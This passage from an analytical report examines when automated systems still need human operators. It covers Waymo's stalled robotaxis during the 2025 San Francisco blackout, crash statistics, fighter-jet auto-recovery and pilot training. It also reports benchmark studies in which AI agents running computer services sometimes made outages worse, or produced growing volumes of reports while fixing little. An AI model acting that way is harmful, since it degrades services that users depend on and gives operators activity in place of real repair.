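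These figures do not measure how busy the agents are, which also depends on how often cars send requests and how long each request takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo told the senator that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential. Without such data, outsiders cannot work out how much spare capacity a company has for an emergency.

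The senator's staff concentrated on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The companies reported averages of 80 to 300 milliseconds. Latency matters a great deal when an agent is steering remotely, but when an agent is advising a stationary car, it matters much less than the wait for a free agent, which can be thousands of times longer.

The senator's office also doubts the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. It cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This case shows that the software's check on human advice can fail, but not how often it does.

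### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation helped cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, the car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer.

This arrangement depended on an agent soon being free. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but sent a surge of requests that its agents could not answer quickly enough.

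Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a timeline in January. The city's transport agency replied for itself, the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some signals go dark. Waymo reports no notable trouble at them for several hours. |
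| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. |
| About 3:00 pm | Power fails at Waymo's own facilities, and it starts recalling some cars. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to remote agents rise well above the usual number. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stationary Waymo car blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
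| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The largest number of reported incidents involving driverless cars occurs. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. This figure counts stops rather than cars, and one car could stop several times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

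People had to retrieve the rest of the cars. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 and that first responders had moved two. But the city recorded first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, and thinks this is an undercount because its staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork.

The dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

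At a regulator's conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's fire dispatch records list three, including one that kept an ambulance from a patient for 40 minutes. The city accepts that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

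Several things slowed the recovery. The remote agents had a backlog, and so did the hotline that emergency crews used to get around it. Waymo did not suspend its service until almost an hour after the surge began, and the suspension did not clear the cars already in the road. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if each agent deals with one car at a time.

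### A worked example of saturation

Myrna Melgar, who chaired the city's hearing on the power cut, told KQED that Waymo's support system was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. A support system can easily meet everyday needs and still be inadequate in a disaster.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles on the road, and each needs one minute of help every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. Its 12 remote staff can each answer 60 an hour, or 720 in total, so they are busy 69% of the time (500/720). If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of about three seconds. A manager might reasonably think the company had too many staff.

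Then a city-wide fault raises demand to 4,000 requests an hour. The staff still answer 720, so the backlog grows by 3,280 an hour. After 15 minutes, 820 requests are waiting. If staff answer them in order, the last will wait

820 / 720 = 1.14 hours, or about 68 minutes.

The system is saturated within minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as before. If the fault ends after those 15 minutes and demand returns to 500 an hour, the staff can clear only 220 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so the backlog will last for about another 3 hours and 45 minutes.

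The example assumes that vehicles keep sending new requests while they wait. If each sends only one at a time, fewer vehicles are free to add to the queue, and about 520 requests are waiting after 15 minutes. The last of these waits about 43 minutes. However, more than half the fleet is now standing still, and the model leaves out the vehicles that get stuck behind them.

To keep up with 4,000 requests an hour, the company would need 67 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could instead reduce demand, as AWS's engineers did when they restricted incoming requests. Taking vehicles off the road early enough would also work, but the company has only a few minutes to notice the surge and decide.

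### Why averages mislead

The company in the example planned for average demand with some margin, which works when vehicles need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a burst water main. There would be about 125 requests in any 15 minutes. If they were independent, the number would usually vary by about 11 (the square root of 125) in either direction. The fault produces 1,000 requests, and the company would find no sign in its records of ordinary days that this could happen.

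The problem is harder to see in a larger fleet because requests caused by unrelated problems vary less relative to their average. Ten vehicles would send an average of five requests an hour, typically varying by about 45%. For 1,000 vehicles, the typical variation falls to about 4.5%. A larger company therefore needs less spare capacity per vehicle to handle unrelated problems. This saving doesn't extend to a power cut across the fleet's whole area, which will produce about twice as many requests if the fleet doubles in size.

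An event that disrupts an automated system can also occupy the people who would step in. The San Francisco power cut put out the traffic signals, disrupted Waymo's depots and gave the fire department 58% more calls than on an average day. A company that relies on firefighters to move its cars will therefore need them most when they are busiest. City officials told the hearing that they did not want first responders to become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo's representatives agreed that companies relied on them too much.

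An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks at the same time as the power supply. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can cope with an earthquake. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of a robotics centre at George Mason University said the blackout was not unusual, because California loses power "all the time".

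### Learning from one event

In defence of driverless fleets, human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, and each has to learn separately to do better, whereas a company can study one power cut and update every car. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars cross junctions there with fewer requests for confirmation. If these changes work, the next similar power cut should cause a much smaller backlog.

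The change also removes some of the human checks that Waymo introduced as a precaution. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, which is encouraging evidence that they can manage without those checks, but Waymo has not published how many of the crossings involved an agent.

Companies do not always learn the general lesson, either. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk went on using test data after an exercise. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". San Francisco had a similar warning six months before the blackout. One day in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. From July 2026, a California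 law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Updating every vehicle at once can improve the whole fleet, but it can also put the same fault in every car. Knight's loss began with an incomplete update and grew when staff tried to reverse the update on the other servers.

### When stopping is a hazard

A driverless vehicle can also stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot. Engineers call the state it should reach a minimal risk condition. For Aurora, this can mean pulling a lorry off the motorway if no remote worker responds. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with its agents. But in the power cut, many cars were still connected and waiting for someone to answer, so they stayed at the junction.

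Stopping works well when the machine is out of everyone's way and waiting makes nothing worse. At Knight, it would have limited the loss. But stopping is hazardous when a vehicle blocks a road that others urgently need, or sits in a fast lane where drivers behind may not expect it. Waymo has a tool that lets specialist staff move a stationary car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

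Traffic can usually get round one stationary car, but several may block a junction. San Francisco's officials worry that stranded cars could block evacuation routes after an earthquake. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, but crash rates do not measure delays to ambulances.

A company also cannot solve the problem by telling its vehicles always to pull over. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road when it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Someone standing in the street could have seen that the taxi should stay still and that the car holding up the ambulance should move.

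## When is a system safer without its operators, and can machines do the adapting?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked junctions because nobody was on board to move them. Yet the same cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Whether a system needs operators on the spot therefore depends on how it performs overall without them and whether a machine can do the adapting they used to do, not just on a record of stranded vehicles or famous rescues.

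### The case for removing people

Some failures happen too fast for a person to help, and Bainbridge accepted that these need an automatic response. Some places are so dangerous that sending an operator there mainly adds someone who could be hurt. If a robot inspecting a damaged reactor makes a mistake, the owner may lose the robot, but nobody receives a dose of radiation.

Removing half of an operator's job can be worse than removing all of it. Someone who only monitors may take over badly, or take over when it would be better to do nothing. Air France 447, for example, would have stayed nearly level for a time if nobody had touched the stick. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) points out that autopilots disengage when they become ineffective, which may return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. Similarly, *Waymo's driverless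 cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and wears down the driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

The earlier break-even example can include this risk. The machine alone failed to recover from 40% of surprises, and each failure cost 10 units. Let m be the share of those failures that a monitor prevents, and s the number of surprises per million operations. The monitor then saves 0.4 × 10 × m × s, or 4ms. Let w be the cost of accidents the monitor causes by intervening wrongly. Leaving wages aside, the monitor is worth keeping only if

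4ms > w

If there are five surprises per million operations and a monitor prevents a quarter of the failures, the monitor prevents five units of loss. If the monitor also causes more than five ordinary accidents over the same number of operations, at one unit each, the company is better off without the monitor. A monitor may also do harm before any surprise occurs, if designers leave out an automatic fallback because they expect a person to step in.

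This argument shows that partly removing the operator can be worse, but not how often it is. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same machine with and without a human monitor. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened under human supervision. IIHS does not give the distance driven under supervision, so nobody can calculate a crash rate to compare with the driverless one. Companies also tend to supervise their newest software in the least familiar places, so a simple comparison would make monitoring look less safe than it is.

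### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can faint from the g-forces. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a training flight on which this happened to a student in an F-16. His instructor could see that the student would hit the ground in less than four seconds, too soon for him to wake up. The aircraft then automatically rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

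The system that saved him is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that it uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and begins a recovery at the last instant. Waiting that long matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers adjusted the path predictions, height margins and recovery manoeuvres to protect pilots in more situations with fewer unnecessary activations.

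Flying an aircraft into the ground while still in control of it accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the automatic recovery system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Some of these pilots might have pulled up by themselves, but the system starts its recovery at the last instant, which leaves little time for that.

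The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes, but that is the developer's own figure. A count of saves has no comparison group. Stronger evidence would compare the rate of such crashes per flying hour in similar aircraft with and without the system.

Auto GCAS responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, so it can handle causes its designers never listed. But it has only one goal and one kind of response, so it would have no alternative if its map were wrong or damage kept the aircraft from climbing as predicted. The pilot also stays on board and does the rest of the flying. The record therefore supports giving a machine full authority over one urgent manoeuvre, which is a much smaller step than removing the pilot.

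### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars offer the largest comparison between a machine with nobody at the controls and people doing similar work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed study. It covers 56.7 million miles and is one of Waymo's own safety publications. The largest reduction it found, relative to human drivers, was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

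In a separate IIHS study published in July 2026, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and years. American companies must report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government, and until 2025 these included scrapes that drivers wouldn't normally report to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, and the human data covered about 222 billion miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the two crash rates per million miles.

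Waymo's safety data page has more recent figures, which cover 271.3 million miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. All rates below are per million miles.

| Source and outcome | Driverless | Human | Difference | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −60% to −76% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
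| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

The last column is a simple calculation from the number of driverless crashes. It treats the human rate as exact, so it leaves out any error in the choice of benchmark, which is probably the larger problem. Even so, all the differences are too large to be due to chance.

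Driverless cars and human drivers also have different kinds of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with a national sample of human crashes. This method does not need mileage data, which most companies do not publish, but it cannot show who crashes more often. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. Most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, so the findings may not hold for its competitors.

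### How fair is the comparison?

People fail to report about half of all crashes, according to IIHS, so police records make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, but Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes uncorrected. Other problems make the driverless cars look safer. The companies write the crash reports themselves, and Jang found that their narratives often leave out important facts. An automatic classifier judged that about 18% of crashes in which an airbag had deployed were not reportable, because the narrative never mentioned the airbag.

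About half of the driverless cars were empty when they crashed, so nobody inside could be hurt. Jang calculates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injured someone. This effect distorts a comparison of how well the software drives, but part of it is a real benefit of removing taxi drivers, because a taxi with a human driver is never empty.

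The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics think comparing old cars with ones full of expensive sensors mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A taxi company would learn more by comparing its driverless cars with sober professional drivers whose cars have the same sensors and brakes. The driverless cars might still be safer, but probably by a smaller margin.

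The benchmark matters most in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate there was 35% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to the streets where its cars drive most, which can raise the human crash rate if those streets are more dangerous than the rest of the city. A single percentage for the city would therefore be misleading, even though both figures may be correct.

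Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on their roads, roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring between three and four deaths, and fewer on city streets, which are less deadly than the country's roads as a whole. If driverless cars had half the national rate, they would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing convincingly that their rate was lower. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would take another six years to reach 1.5 billion.

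Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from an earlier period and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

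### Do these records test adaptation?

In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars must have met many unusual situations, and their low injury rate is good evidence that they usually handle them without hurting anyone. But the published rates do not separate unusual conditions from ordinary ones. A fleet could cut crashes on normal days by 90% and do worse than human drivers in floods or blackouts, and the average would hardly change. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise accident appears earlier, has argued that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams.

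Waymo's staff also keep the cars away from some difficult conditions. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around roadworks. The Arizona Daily Star found no federal record of a Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway roadworks, so the company seems to have acted before the problem caused a crash there. That was sensible, but it was people who noticed what the cars couldn't handle and decided what to do about it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to city roads mapped in advance as a limit on the data.

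After a crash, people may still have to fetch the driverless car. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies collect a car that cannot start driving itself again, even if it is barely damaged. Damage does not explain the difference in towing, because the driverless car was more often the stationary one that somebody else had hit.

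Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but they mostly avoid surprises instead of adapting to them. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and vehicles off the track, and control centre staff handle many of the remaining problems. Comparing their safety with that of other metros is difficult because driverless lines tend to be newer and to have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver. Researchers would need to compare lines with the same doors and signalling. If the driverless lines were at least as safe, that would show that engineers can build a railway that rarely needs a driver to adapt, but it would be little evidence about driverless vehicles on open roads.

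### What adapting requires

A machine that took over the adapting would need at least four abilities. The crew of Qantas flight 32 used all of them after the engine burst:

- Detecting that its model is wrong. The crew realised that the messages on the display could not be treated as a set of separate faults.
- Revising its goals. They gave up on Sydney and circled near Singapore.
- Finding new means. They tested how the damaged aircraft handled before relying on it to land.
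- Knowing when to ask for help. They made use of the extra pilots on board.

Machines already have each ability to some degree in limited settings. Waymo's cars, for example, contact remote agents for help. How far each ability extends is a more useful question than whether machines can adapt at all.

### Aircraft that compensate for damage

An ordinary autopilot uses settings that suit an undamaged aircraft. An adaptive one compares how the aircraft responds with how it should respond, and changes its settings to reduce the difference. Suppose a climb normally needs the elevator, the control surface on the tail, to move 15 degrees, and damage halves the elevator's effect. An adaptive autopilot can detect the weaker response and command 30 degrees. But if the elevator can move only 25 degrees, no change in settings will let the aircraft complete the manoeuvre.

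Control engineers have borrowed the term "capacity for manoeuvre" from research on how people keep something in reserve. The later version of *Shared control between pilots and autopilots* uses it to measure how close an aircraft's controls are to their limits. In its example, the original climb needs 30 degrees of control movement but only 25 are available, so someone has to accept a gentler climb. Using all 25 degrees gives 83% of the original manoeuvre and leaves nothing for a gust, while using 20 gives 67% and keeps 5 degrees in reserve. Choosing between these options means choosing between goals, and the choice depends on whether the aircraft has to clear a mountain or only keep to a schedule.

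*Resilient Flight Control* (Farjadian, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) gives that choice to the pilot. In its design, the pilot detects that something is wrong, estimates how bad it is and reduces the demands on the aircraft, while an adaptive autopilot carries out the commands as accurately as it can. Woods worked on the paper, and the design turns his idea of graceful extensibility into something engineers can calculate.

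The later version of the shared-control paper describes two ways of combining pilot and autopilot, both tested with people in the loop. Both use capacity for manoeuvre as a common measure, so that control can pass smoothly between pilot and autopilot. This addresses the badly timed handover that Eraslan and colleagues describe. A fall in this capacity can warn the pilot before the autopilot reaches its limit, a warning that the pilots of Air France 447 did not have.

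This research shows that a machine can find new ways to use a known set of controls, and do it faster than a pilot. It largely leaves a person to detect unfamiliar faults and revise goals. The measure also covers only the limits that engineers have described. It will register an elevator close to its limit but may miss a false sensor reading, because the autopilot could fly the aircraft into the ground with plenty of control left.

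### AI agents on faults in computer services

Computer services are a harder test, because a fault can begin in any of thousands of components. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by itself, now attempt some of the work that AWS's engineers did in October 2025. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 90 problems in running services. The agent had to explain what caused each problem and then fix it, and the researchers checked whether the service had recovered.

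The agents fixed between 40% and 79% of the faults. They did much worse on kinds of faults that earlier tests had not included, such as a failing disk or several faults that kept each other going. The figures below show how often each agent both explained and fixed the fault when no distractions were added.

| Agent and model | 34 problems from earlier tests | 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
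| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 10.3% |

Thirteen problems are too few for precise figures. Claude Code's score on the new failures rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances, which are unlikely to have helped it. The new failures may also be harder. Experienced engineers would find some of them difficult, and Clark and colleagues compare the agents with one another, not with people.

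The way the agents failed is more informative. In one problem, a disk sometimes returned errors when read. Every agent blamed the application's error handling, and neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed checking the disk in repeated runs. The agents generally pursued the first plausible fault they found, and in several cases they dismissed evidence of the real cause because it did not fit their explanation. Woods would call this getting stuck in an outdated approach. The crews of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 also never found the causes of their problems.

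The agents were better at noticing that a repair had not worked. Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts when its explanation of the fault was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, without being told which. The agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of the faults they had explained wrongly, depending on the agent. Sometimes the agent had corrected its explanation along the way, and sometimes it had recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, which can restore a service even without an explanation.

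When production services fail, they usually have several faults at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment, and called on the agent every two minutes. For each fault, the agent earned a third of the marks for grouping the right alerts, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for repairing the fault before it was removed on schedule after four to twelve minutes.

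The best of ten methods, which combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with a language model for diagnosis and repair, scored 41.3 out of 100. A set of fixed rules with no AI had the second-highest score, 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. In one case, an agent identified the faulty service but tried three remedies that did not work. It reached the right one two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late.

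As faults accumulated, most of the agents wrote more reports without doing much more to fix anything. One went from about 4 reports per call to more than 35. The same agent fully handled 16.7% of faults when there were five in a run, 6.7% when there were ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways, but the pattern looks like saturation. Some agents made things worse. One left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had touched the service, though the same method with a different model did slightly better than doing nothing.

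Sixty faults an hour is far more than a normal service has, and a human team might also do badly. Tian and colleagues kept each run under $8 and used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest models of the time. Their results show that the tested agents were not ready to run a service alone under heavy load, but are a poor basis for predicting how the next models will perform.

### Tests with no instructions

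AI models have improved at unfamiliar tasks fast enough to make such predictions risky. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, places a program in small game-like worlds without telling it the rules or the aim. The program has to work out both by experimenting, and then achieve the aim. People can solve all of the worlds. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test in March, reported a score below 1% for the best AI model. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

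The claim that machines cannot handle anything new is therefore no longer a safe reason for keeping operators. Woods's view that catching the breakdown of plans is "a fundamentally human capability" needs evidence about particular machines and tasks. But it would be premature to conclude that machines can do the adapting, because a program taking this test faces an unfamiliar world from the first move. An operator's hardest task is often to notice that a familiar situation is no longer familiar. The agents that never checked the disk failed at this step, before they needed to invent anything.

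### What the tests leave out

A program can learn the rules of a game by making mistakes, since the worst it can do is lose. A pilot with a damaged aircraft also has to experiment, but must choose experiments that the aircraft will survive. The Qantas crew tested their control of the aircraft at a safe height, where they would still have had time to respond to a bad result. The service tests are closer to the pilot's situation because a wrong repair can make a running service worse, but the services have no real customers and the researchers can restore them afterwards.

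*SRE-Marathon* puts agents under the time pressure of an emergency, and they did badly. ARC-AGI-3 does not impose that pressure. A model that needs ten minutes of reasoning to reach the right answer may work well in a cloud outage but be useless in an aircraft close to the ground. Neither service test gives the agent a colleague to consult, so they cannot measure whether it asks for help when it should.

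These tests also judge each agent alone, whereas a company would run many copies. Suppose one checker misses a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the misses of two checkers. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10% and the checkers fail independently, both will miss 1% of faults. If ρ is 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. If they are copies that always fail together, both will miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. In the case of the failing disk, another copy of the same agent would probably have blamed the application too. People also share blind spots, as when many airline crews dismissed the A330's stall warning. But crews with different training and experience are less alike than copies of one program, and a crew that spots the problem can warn the others. Companies could recover some of this variety by using models from different developers,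 if those models do not make the same mistakes.

The remaining gap concerns goals. Most tests fix the goal in advance, or at least have a right answer, so that researchers can score the agent. During a blackout, a robotaxi company may have to choose between completing its passengers' trips, clearing a junction for ambulances and keeping its cars away from unlit traffic lights. A machine might choose as well as a person would, but someone still has to answer for the choice. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett argues that a person can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. American aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is on the ground. A pilot who lacks the time or information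 to change the machine's decision will therefore have to answer for a choice made by its designers.

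## What preserves the ability to adapt when a system is automated?

People who remain responsible for an automated system must be able to change what it does. To do that, they need skill, up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing, controls that work, and enough colleagues to cope with a surprise. Automation can weaken all of these, and a measure that protects one may not protect the others. For example, a pilot who flies by hand every week stays in practice but may still not realise that a sensor is giving the autopilot false readings.

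### Manual practice

The simplest remedy for lack of practice is to switch the automation off when it is safe. In its 2022 circular on flightpath management, the FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially whole flights. It also suggests varying which aids are on. A pilot might steer by hand one day while the autothrottle holds the speed, and on another day fly without the autopilot, the autothrottle or the flight director. Without the flight director, the pilot also has to work out where to steer.

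The circular leaves the decision to the captain, who should consider the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. It advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. That caution is reasonable because nobody knows how many hours a pilot needs. But the circular is only advice, so an airline can choose to do very little.

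European advice is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin that is also not binding, likewise says that constant use of automation does not maintain manual skill, but it recommends that airlines assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

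The two agencies are weighing the same risks and benefits. Hand flying adds to the crew's workload and is usually less precise, so each practice session slightly raises the risk of that flight to lower the risk of a rare emergency. EASA asks airlines to track deviations in their flight data and adjust their policies. The data will show the added risk from practice within months, but an airline may go decades without an emergency that shows the benefit.

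The evidence for regular practice comes mostly from comparisons between pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites Haslbeck and Hoermann's tests of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. This suggests that a long career does not replace recent practice. A speaker quoted in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reported seeing more pilots whose own corrections make the aircraft swing about, as Bainbridge predicted, but that is an impression rather than a measurement.

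It is also unclear how much hand-flying practice the advice has led to. According to Gan and Gan, the FAA began encouraging pilots to fly by hand three years before a 2016 review, in which the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did so.

Some rules set a minimum for recent experience. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. The shift rule keeps operators familiar with the plant, but an operator in a highly automated control room may control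 very little by hand during a shift, so the tests and practice with abnormal events matter at least as much as the hours.

### Training for surprises

Normal flights give pilots little practice at diagnosing faults, so airlines use simulators. But the FAA warns that many required exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure a pilot's skill at anything else. It recommends adding unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. It also notes that accident and incident reports link pilots' hand-flying errors during abnormal events to weak thinking skills.

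In a predictable exercise, pilots can skip the first step in handling a real emergency, which is to work out what has gone wrong. This may be why Casner's team found that airline pilots handled familiar failures less well when they came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained one group of pilots in a simulator with predictable scenarios and another with unpredictable, varied ones, and the second group coped better with a later surprise. A single simulator study cannot show how long the benefit lasts or how far it extends to kinds of failure the training didn't cover.

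New scenarios also stop being surprising once pilots tell their colleagues about them, so instructors have to keep inventing more. Simulator time is expensive, and an exercise can leave out the things that make a real failure confusing, as Boeing's test of MCAS did.

### Handing the task back for short periods

Training can maintain skills over months and years, but a skilled operator may still lose track of a process after a few hours of watching it. One remedy is adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between person and machine as they work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) briefly returned an automated task to people and found that they were better at noticing the automation's failures after it resumed. Bainbridge's account of the operator's mental picture would predict this.

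In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 later studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation had modest benefits for performance and for handling failures, and somewhat larger benefits for workload. Johnson reports these benefits as Hedges' g, which can be read like the d in the studies of skill decay.

| Outcome | Average benefit (g) | 95% interval |
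|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. The safety row combines several measures, including situation awareness, because laboratory studies can rarely count accidents. The averages also mix comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work, but a designer who has already decided to automate needs only the comparison with fixed automation.

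Systems that changed the division of work between operator and machine in response to signs of the operator's state, such as high workload, brought the largest benefits. Those that responded to a drop in performance brought the smallest and least consistent benefits, and some operators worried about losing control of the task whenever they made a mistake. Every change is also a handover, and an operator who misses one may believe the machine is still doing the job.

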